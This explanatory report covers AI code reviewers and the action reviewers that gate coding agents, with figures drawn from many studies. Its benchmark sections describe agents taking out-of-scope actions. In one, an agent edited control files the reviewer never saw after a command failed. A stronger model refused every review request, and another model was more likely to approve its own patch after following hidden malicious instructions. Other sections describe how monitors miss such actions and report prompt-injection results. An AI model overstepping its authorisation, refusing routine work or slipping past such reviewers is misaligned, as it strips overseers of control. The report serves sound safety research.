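Suppose each of two reviewers misses 45% of faults, and a faulty change gets through only if both approve it. If they miss faults independently, both miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 45% and the second reviewer adds nothing. The error correlation, r, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. When each reviewer misses a share p of the faults,

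share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

| Error correlation r | Both reviewers miss | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 45% | 55% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for reviewers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

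The reviewers' miss rates also limit the share of faulty changes that both miss, whatever the correlation. That share can't exceed the smaller rate, and it can't fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). At low effort in the Django experiment, Haiku missed 78% of the faulty changes and Opus missed 67%, so the share that both missed must have been between 45% and 67%. Even with the least possible overlap in their misses, the pair would have been a poor gate.

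Correlation between two reviewers' misses does proportionally more harm when the reviewers are good. If each misses 5% of faults, both will miss 0.25% of faults when their misses are independent, but 1.4%, nearly six times as many, when their misses correlate at r = 0.25. If each misses 45%, the same correlation raises joint misses by less than a third.

A second reviewer who can block changes also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently rejects 6% of sound changes, together they reject almost 12%. The combined rate is lower when their errors are correlated, because reviewers who make the same mistakes also tend to reject the same sound changes.

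### Repeating the same review

A second review by the same model may add very little. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, 11 of them on faulty changes, and no verdict changed. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. Related models can also miss the same faults. The researchers had wrongly left three changes out of the main experiment and later gave them to Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at all three effort levels. All 27 reviews approved the changes, although the researchers considered two of the three faulty.

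Results vary more when reviewers list problems instead of giving a single verdict. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested two versions of a multi-model review pipeline, running each three times on eight pieces of code that each had a planted fault. Both versions had identical instructions for the first round, yet in that round one found the fault in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. A second round added three catches in one version and two in the other, all on the same piece of code. With so few cases, chance in the first round affected the number of catches more than the second round did.

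### When a model judges its own work

A model may also rate its own work too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code and on actions such as forwarding confidential emails. They had models rate work in the same conversation that produced it, then compared those ratings with ratings of the same work in a new conversation. Models tended to rate the work as more correct and less risky in the original conversation.

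The bias was stronger for bad work, so it made good and bad work harder to tell apart. In one test, when the model rated patches in a new conversation, it scored a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in its next reply and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The broken patches failed ordinary tests, so they were probably easier to spot than the Django faults, which had passed such tests. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch in which it had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

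Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and letting it reason for longer did not reliably remove the bias. Starting the review in a new conversation mostly avoids it. The bias was much weaker on code by other authors, so tests on such code can miss it. A company that wants to know how well its agent checks itself should test it on work the agent has just done.

Models may also prefer code that resembles their own even if they don't know who wrote it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku picked its own solutions to short programming tasks over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek also picked Claude's solutions about 64% of the time. When only one solution included a written description of what the code does, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. Its preference for its own code disappeared once the researchers standardised the style.

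*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out a related flaw in early research on this bias. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be judging them correctly.

### How often AI products review their own changes

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million GitHub changes by AI agents in public records from January 2024 to April 2026. They found an AI review for 248,641 of these (9%). For 208,145 of those reviewed changes (84%), the same AI product wrote and reviewed the change.

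| Product that wrote the change | Changes with an AI review | Share reviewed by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |

Copilot accounts for 80% of the same-product reviews, so the overall share mostly reflects how people use Copilot. A different AI product also reviewed some of these changes. People may have reviewed some too, but the researchers could not see whether they had.

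The comment counts give no sign that products review their own changes more leniently. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on those by other products. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own changes, while Codex showed almost no difference. But a few changes with many comments produced most of the gap, and a product's own changes and those by others may differ in size and difficulty.

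We can't tell from these records whether AI reviewers are biased, because nobody knows how many faults the changes contained. Competing products may also run the same model, and one product may run several, so a review by a different product isn't necessarily a review by a different model.

### One planted-fault test of a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most direct test of a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five faults in each piece, 150 in total. Claude and three models from other companies (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) reviewed the work in 900 sessions.

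In the main comparison, each reviewer started a fresh session and saw only the finished work. Claude found 56 of the 150 faults and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found.

| Two reviews of the same work | Faults that at least one review found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once, GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

Sixty-five faults, or 43%, escaped both Claude and GPT-5.4. If their misses had been independent, reviewers with the same individual miss rates would both have missed about 54. By the general formula, this difference corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3. The two models complemented each other, but less than independent reviewers would have. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of faults caught only from 57% to 58%.

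The lead of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006 after correction), but it doesn't show that the difference between the reviewers caused it. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 faults, so the second Claude review was much weaker than the GPT-5.4 review. A stronger second reviewer would find more faults even if it were not especially good at catching the ones Claude misses. In the work where both sessions succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 faults and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance.

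The overlap figures give some support to the idea that different models notice different faults. In the main comparison, Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 41% of the faults that either found. Across all the runs, the average overlap was 52% between two Claude reviews, 59% between two GPT-5.4 reviews, 46% between a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review, and 37% between a Claude review and a Gemini Flash review. But overlap also falls when one reviewer finds fewer faults, so these figures are only suggestive.

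A fresh session alone did not help Claude catch more faults. It found 27% on average, compared with 28% when it reviewed the work in the conversation where it had produced it. Its comments in the fresh session were somewhat more often right, but the overall difference could be chance. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation gave significantly worse results than a fresh review. The lack of a clear benefit from a fresh session alone seems to conflict with the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but Claude had planted the faults in separate sessions, so it may not have treated them as its own recent work. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, which could have offset some of the benefit.

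Only a third of the material was code. On the code, Claude scored slightly better than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines catches and false alarms, but GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials. A team that reviews only code may gain less from mixing models than the main result suggests.

Song, the sole author, also reports serious problems with the data:

- In one run of Claude reviewing in its original conversation, 92% of the comments appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song excluded this run.
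- The remaining Claude records include no raw output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote.
- A program matched comments to planted faults partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. It may have missed some of Claude's correct comments, and nobody checked the matches by hand.
- The main comparison used one of the better combinations of runs. Mixed pairs found 45 to 57% of the faults and pairs of Claude reviews found 30 to 43%.

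The last point is partly reassuring, because even the worst mixed pair did slightly better than the best Claude pair. Song also ran the comparison on an older public set of AI answers, where a mixed pair caught only half a percentage point more than two reviews by the same model. Mixing models is worth testing, but this experiment is too weak a basis for predicting how much a company would gain.

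### How similar different models' mistakes are

Larger studies, mostly on multiple-choice questions, also suggest that the errors of models from different companies are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

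The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it isn't an error correlation and can't be used in the joint-miss formula. When a reviewer misses a faulty change, the wrong verdict is always approval, so a company needs to know how often both reviewers approve the same faulty change.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 130 models, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. The researchers also had nine models judge written answers by 39 others, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged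 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

If these trends continue, better reviewers will miss fewer faults, but their misses will overlap more. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested code review.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a model from another family reduces shared errors. They used 15 models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, to judge whether a fixed set of claims was true. Their main comparison used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a judgment from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The table gives results for two kinds of probe.

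| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accepted, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accepted, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Using a second model from a different family made errors less correlated, but barely changed how many false claims got past both models. Under the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from each model's own error rate. A modest drop in correlation therefore lowered the joint error rate by about one percentage point at most, and a less accurate second model could cancel that out.

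The share of false claims that both models accepted varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A company should therefore choose a pair by testing both models on the same known faults, rather than by picking two different brands. Nogueira and colleagues report a similar result for writing software in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), in which they combined programs written by different models. Reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and the gain depended heavily on which models they combined.

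Without known faults to test against, a company can measure only some of the errors that two AI reviewers share. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, and this can be seen without an answer key. But if both consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth. It therefore gives a minimum for shared errors but no useful maximum.

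### Giving the second reviewer different information

Two reviewers can also miss the same fault because they rely on the same wrong information. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested this by having two AI calls review unsafe proposals from AI agents. A proposal went through only if both calls approved it. The researchers varied whether the second call used a different model and whether it drew on an independent source of data.

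| Unsafe proposals that both calls approved | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model. The benefit was largest when the shared source was out of date. In that case, two different models approved 82% of unsafe proposals if both used the outdated source, but 7% if one of them used a different source. When all the sources were unreliable, two different models with separate sources still approved 41% of unsafe proposals.

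The researchers built the test around faulty data, so it probably favours switching to a different source more than ordinary code review would. Still, the test suggests that a second code reviewer may be more useful if it checks something the first didn't, for example by running the program on real inputs while the first compares the code with the user's request.

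## AI reviewers that approve or block agents' actions

When a code reviewer misses a fault, testers and colleagues can still find it before release. An action reviewer usually has only one chance to stop a bad action, because the agent acts as soon as the reviewer approves. In the companies' own tests, Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and OpenAI's caught 90%. When outside researchers gave agents vaguely worded jobs, the reviewers missed more than half of such actions, mostly because they had not been given the limits of what the agent was allowed to do.

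### Anthropic's reviewer, step by step

Anthropic described its design in March 2026. Claude Code sorts every step the agent proposes into one of three groups:

- Steps that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do steps that match a permission rule the user has written, unless the rule is broad enough to let the agent run any code.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead.
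- Everything else goes to the action reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

The reviewer has two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning. If it objects, the second reads the same material and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic pays for reasoning on only a few.

The prompt tells the reviewer to judge what a command would really do, and to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who asks for a clean-up of branches hasn't agreed to a mass deletion. The prompt also lists a few exceptions and more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as switching off logging or sending internal data outside the company. When the reviewer blocks a step, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,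 Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

Human code review mostly assumes a well-meaning author, and reviewers rely on the author's account to understand a change. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands from its reviewer, which therefore had to work without such an account. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages, so that the reviewer received only the commands. That version missed the fewest harmful actions, but without those messages it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

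| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real cases of overstepping | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can only reduce false alarms and add misses. By these figures, the second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flagged and about 11% of the overstepping ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

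According to its August 2026 article, Anthropic now gives the reviewer information about whether an upload's destination is public and what unsaved work a command might discard. The company also added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request. These and other changes cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so the gain doesn't come only from fixing known cases.

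### OpenAI's reviewer, step by step

Codex relies more on its sandbox. By default, the agent needs no review to read files, edit files in certain folders, or run commands there without network access. The reviewer judges only requests to go beyond these limits, such as to contact a website or edit a file in another folder.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent, which in April 2026 ran on GPT-5.4 at a low effort setting. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, earlier commands with their results, and the request under review. It doesn't see the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. OpenAI therefore hides less from its reviewer than Anthropic does.

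After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a safer alternative or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far by sending out data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer issued seven denials. The agent found another way after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, it would have stopped 720 times.

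If every request users approved was sound, OpenAI's false alarm rate is 0.9%. That is about twice Anthropic's, but the companies drew their samples differently. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer is not a guarantee, partly because it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

### Strictness as a setting

How readily people approve code depends on habit, trust and workplace culture, which are hard to change. An AI reviewer's operator sets its standard in writing. The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer is told to "err on the side of blocking", and the second stage gets the same prompt with only the last instruction changed. The different wording probably explains part of the gap in false alarms between the stages, although the second stage also uses reasoning. Other reviewers return a probability that an action is harmful, and the operator picks the threshold for blocking.

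The right setting depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose 10,000 actions reach Anthropic's reviewer and 10 of them are harmful.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

With both stages, the reviewer correctly blocks about 8 actions and wrongly blocks about 40. The second stage avoids about 800 wrong blocks but lets through one more harmful action. That is worthwhile if the harm is small, but it may not be if the extra action wipes a live database, since an agent that is wrongly blocked usually only has to try again.

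Harmful actions may really be this rare. OpenAI's reviewer denied 7 actions in the snapshot. Even if all 7 were harmful and the reviewer caught 90% of harmful actions, only about 8 would have reached it.

The number of blocks also says little about how much good a reviewer does. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is doing real work. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If a session has 26 harmless actions that need review, the chance of at least one wrong block is

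1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%.

### A test with vague requests

Anthropic's reviewer does much worse when a request doesn't make clear what the agent may touch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a test with 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The system held several jobs with similar names, and the agent was supposed to leave most of them alone. Some requests named the exact target, while others gave only a range of tickets or a vague hint.

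The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A stronger Claude model labeled each one by comparing it with a list of permitted targets. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 actions the reviewer saw | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
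| The 93 file edits it didn't see | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The reviewer blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions it saw and 32% of the authorised ones, so its verdicts did not help distinguish between them.

The file edits show a gap in the reviewer's coverage. The test stored its lists of jobs and files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the relevant list instead. Claude Code allows such edits because programmers can undo them later, but that does little good if the file controls a running system. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary programming, where most project files contain only code.

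The reviewer was stricter but no more accurate when a request concerned a live system. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. It seems to have reacted to the general danger of a command rather than to whether the user had allowed that target.

### Three products and the rule nobody wrote down

Yang, Zhou and colleagues explain most of these misses in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). They ran the AmPermBench requests on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar product that uses Alibaba's Qwen models. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. The reviewers approved 54% of them in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. None of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

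In this test, Codex also sent commands inside the sandbox for review, which it doesn't do by default, so its figure doesn't describe its normal use.

The researchers then submitted the recorded actions again without running them, changing one thing at a time. A stronger model from the same company didn't reliably help:

- In Codex, misses went from 77 to 82 of 84.
- In Qwen Code, they went from 25 to 26 of 35.
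- In Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

More information didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the actions under the same procedure. The models missed 58% when they saw only the request and the commands, and 62% when they also saw the results of earlier commands. Adding facts about each target, such as its owner, lowered the figure to 59%. The extra information did reduce false alarms, from 25% to 16%.

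For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that made them out of scope appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files from certain tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so. A reviewer who knew that a file belonged to a colleague still wouldn't know that it was off limits, and many careful people would have approved the same deletion.

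So the researchers added a scope rule to each request. This sentence limited the agent to certain files, such as those in the development area that belong to Alex and are part of the login software, without naming individual files.

| | Misses without the rule | Misses with the rule | False alarms without the rule | False alarms with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
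| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in every product, whereas changing a reviewer's strictness normally reduces one and increases the other. The drop in Codex's false alarms could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The figures without the rule come from repeat runs, which is why Claude Code's 67% differs from the original 54%. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions across three runs, so a single run on a set this small gives only a rough estimate.

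Once the models had the rule, more information helped. Under the common procedure, the rule alone cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of earlier commands cut them to 2%. A reviewer needs both to judge the cancellation of a job, for example, because the command contains only the job's number, and a reviewer that doesn't know who owns the job can't apply the rule. The models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations with the rule alone and 4% when they also had the earlier results. These extra misses are a drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide those results.

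Codex had a different weakness. Its reviewer sometimes recognised that an action exceeded the user's limits but approved it anyway. The reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with scope rules, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. A firmer approval policy might prevent these approvals.

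The scope rules helped the agents even more than they helped the reviewers. When the three products ran all 128 tasks again with these rules, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code and from 34% to 99% in Codex. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a related benchmark, supports the idea that vague requests are the underlying problem. It reports that agents consistently overstepped across products and models when harmless instructions left the target or its limits unclear.

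These results are probably the best that scope rules can achieve. Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so every rule was correct and complete. Real users forget cases, and the study didn't test incomplete or incorrect rules.

### Rules with examples on both sides of the line

Companies can also write standing rules that apply to every request. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested how to word these rules, using 2,643 synthetic actions and 28 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Most of the reviewers were decision models, which return a probability for each rule instead of writing an answer. A rule counted as triggered if its probability was at least 50%.

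One-sentence definitions worked fairly well, but small error rates added up. With definitions alone, a model called Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of the violations and wrongly triggered each rule about 2.5% of the time. The test checked 23 such rules on every action. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless action would be

1 − 0.975²³ ≈ 44%.

The real figure was 31%, or 77 of 252 harmless actions, which is still far too many interruptions.

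Beno then added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. For instance, a trial run that deletes nothing can look like a real deletion. The examples raised the catch rate of all 23 models by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points and reduced false alarms for 21 of them. Jev 1.14 caught 98.2% of violations and interrupted only 4.8% of harmless actions. Beno's examples clarified what counted as a violation, unlike the checklist in the security experiment, which covered where to look and helped people little.

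Most of the gain carried over to new kinds of task. For the strongest models, most of it also carried over to versions that described commands without naming them, so these models had apparently learned the boundary instead of matching words. Cutting off the end of long actions lowered most models' catch rates by 9 to 39 points, though only 20 actions were long enough to test this.

The 98% does not predict performance in real use, because AI models wrote and labelled the actions, and the labels followed the same detailed boundaries that the examples described. A "miss" under the short definition may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague rule. Beno's company, Agent Approve, is also developing a reviewer of this kind.

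### Seeing what a command does

Sometimes even a clear rule isn't enough, because the text of a command doesn't show its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever clean-up instructions a project contains. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code.

Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the snapshot. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool destroyed a file it should have left alone. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

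| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44% | 52% |
| The command and the conversation | 18% | 62% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 4% | 62% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 8% | 1% |
| The command and the observed effects, without the conversation | 1% | 0% |

Adding the conversation reduced harm, but the reviewer also blocked more of the harmless twins. Adding the prediction reduced harm further and left the number of harmless twins blocked unchanged. The reviewer needed the observed effects to stop most of the harm and still let nearly all the harmless twins through. It also did slightly better without the conversation, as Anthropic's reviewer did with a shorter record, but the difference is only a few tasks.

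Wu and colleagues also tried Claude Code's built-in reviewer, and 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but they ran it on an OpenAI model, so this isn't the product's normal performance. The tasks also suit Caper especially well, because the harm was never visible in the command. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, such as a message or a change to a remote database, so a reviewer still has to approve or block those actions before they run.

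### Why the companies' rates look so much better

Anthropic's 17% and AmPermBench's 70% cover different kinds of mistake. An employee had recognised each of Anthropic's cases as wrong, and the planted commands that its reviewer caught 89% of the time were clearly dangerous. In AmPermBench, an out-of-scope action could look just like an authorised one. Ji and colleagues themselves say the two rates aren't comparable.

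The share of oversteps a reviewer misses for a given user depends on the mix of obvious oversteps and ones that break an unstated rule. If the reviewer misses 17% of the obvious ones and 70% of the others, it misses 22% overall when one overstep in ten breaks an unstated rule, and 44% when half do. Nobody has published the real mix, and it probably varies a lot between a person working alone on a small project and a team that shares servers.

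The false alarm rates differ for a similar reason. Most actions in everyday programming, such as running tests, are plainly harmless, so a reviewer can approve nearly all of them and have a low false alarm rate. The authorised actions in AmPermBench were deletions, cancellations and restarts. A rate of 0.4% on everyday work therefore doesn't show how often the reviewer blocks a risky step that the user wants. On a set of banking and messaging tasks, Yang and colleagues measured false alarm rates of about 12% for Claude Code, 13% for Qwen Code and 0.7% for Codex.

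How much harm gets through also depends on the agent. Anthropic commissioned a test in which web pages and other material contained hostile instructions. With no reviewer or other safeguards, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's agent and 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. With each company's safeguards on, the rates fell to 5.8% and zero. Anthropic's reviewer had almost nothing left to catch, so the zero is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works.

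### Reviewing a whole plan

Reviewing one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, such as connecting a test program to a live database and later running tests that empty every table. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that blocking unsafe single actions may not make the whole task safe. An AI reviewer that read the agent's plan first might catch such problems, but very few published tests measure how well this works.

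Neither company's reviewer is designed to approve plans. In Claude Code, the user does that. The closest its reviewer comes is checking the assignment when one agent hands part of its work to another. It does so before the second agent starts, because that agent would otherwise treat the assignment as the user's own request. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for this check.

In the most direct work, *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Safiron to judge complete plans, using harmless plans into which a program had inserted risks. They report that Safiron consistently beat strong alternatives on their own benchmark, whose scenarios people had checked. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many faulty plans Safiron would approve for a coding agent at work.

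Other studies use an AI judge to assess plans but don't properly test the judge. In *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot on answering questions, the judge rejected all five plans it reviewed. The rejections may have been right, since agents succeeded in 1 of 12 runs when they followed a plan and in 12 of 15 when they had none. But because the judge approved nothing, the pilot doesn't show whether it can recognise a good plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a model to score each plan given the goal and the available tools, but only to compare agents, not to approve or block anything.

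*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) questions whether a model can judge plans, because a judge that couldn't solve the task itself may not recognise a correct solution. This objection applies more to judging whether a plan will work than to judging whether it is safe. A reviewer that doesn't know how to redesign a database can still notice that a plan deletes the old one without a backup.

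Some designs for reviewing actions are also used to review plans. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a system whose planner must explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the system doesn't show the judge that explanation. The system also checks whether parts of an instruction that are acceptable separately would be dangerous together, which an action reviewer that sees only one step can't do.

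A plan could also be a good place for a scope rule, because users already read plans more carefully than single requests. The agent could list in the plan what it intends to touch and what it will leave alone. Yang and colleagues didn't test rules obtained this way, so it is unknown whether users would notice a missing one.
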